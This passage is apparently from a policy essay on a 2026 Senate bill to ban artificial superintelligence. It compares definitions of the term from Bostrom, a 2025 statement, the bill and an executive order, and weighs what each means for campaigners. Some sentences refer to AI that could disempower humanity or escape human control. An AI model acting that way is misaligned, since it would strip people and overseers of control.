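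Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions of the AI that nobody would be allowed to develop or deploy. The first is AI that shows, or could easily be modified to show, abilities that "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The second is AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. A new federal department would enforce the ban, and individuals who broke it could go to prison for up to 20 years.

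The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI until that department had rules in place. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) gives the threshold as 10²⁵ computing operations in training, a tenth of the figure in California's law. Casar told reporters that this would not pause all AI, and praised medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorse the bill, but gives it little chance in a Republican Congress.

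| Who | What counts as superintelligence | What they want done with it |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | An intellect far beyond the best humans in almost every field | Solve the problem of controlling it first |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all mental tasks | Prohibit it until there is scientific consensus and public support |
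| Sanders and Casar, 2026 | AI that matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | Ban it permanently |
| Executive order, 2026 | Everything that federal law calls AI | Use more of it, and lead the world in it |

In early December Sanders declared AI a "national emergency" and again called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Under the executive branch's definition of superintelligence, the ban would cover spam filters, weather models and the Energy Department's twelve projects, and would make the pause redundant. This is an inference from the two definitions, and neither Sanders nor the Future of Life Institute is known to have made this complaint.

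If Congress passed the bill, courts would read "artificial superintelligence" as Sanders and Casar defined it, because a statute can define its own terms and an executive order about the wording of press releases cannot change them. Official descriptions of the bill would be harder to follow. Its first definition begins "An artificial intelligence system that", so an agency that followed the order when summarising the bill would have to say that the government was banning some Super Intelligence and promoting the rest.

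The greater risk is to the slogan "Ban superintelligence", which was useful because it named something most people neither had nor wanted, and did not threaten the AI on their phones. If the public adopted Trump's meaning, an opponent could say that campaigners wanted to ban the software that reads medical scans, and Casar would have to repeat his reassurance every time. Officials could also point out that the country already had Super Intelligence and had come to no harm. People cannot hear the capitals and space that distinguish Trump's term in conversation. The space does not always distinguish it in print either, since Cappelletti's story, written the day after the UN speech, has Sanders asking whether people want "a super intelligence" that could escape human control.

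The term has been only half captured so far. A much better-known speaker, the president, has given it a new meaning, as Kurzweil did with "singularity", but that meaning has not displaced the old one. Journalists still explain that the word usually refers to a machine beyond human ability, and Giella's article does so under a separate heading. With 9% of the public in favour, the president's version may last no longer than his administration.

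The campaigners' allies have also stretched the word "superintelligence". The bill covers AI that merely matches people across a broad range of tasks, which is closer to what most researchers call AGI than to anything in Bostrom's book. Journalists covering the bill mostly wrote "exceeds" and left out "match", which hid the difference. The difference matters in practice because the summary doesn't specify whether "human" means an average person or an expert. If it means an average person, the leading models of 2026 arguably qualify already, and the new department would have to supervise the destruction of products that millions of people use. Sanders and Casar may intend that, but many signatories of the 2025 statement did not ask for it.

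Campaigners could avoid both problems by describing the ability they fear. The Future of Life Institute did this in its 2025 poll, which asked about "superhuman AI", a phrase the executive order doesn't affect.
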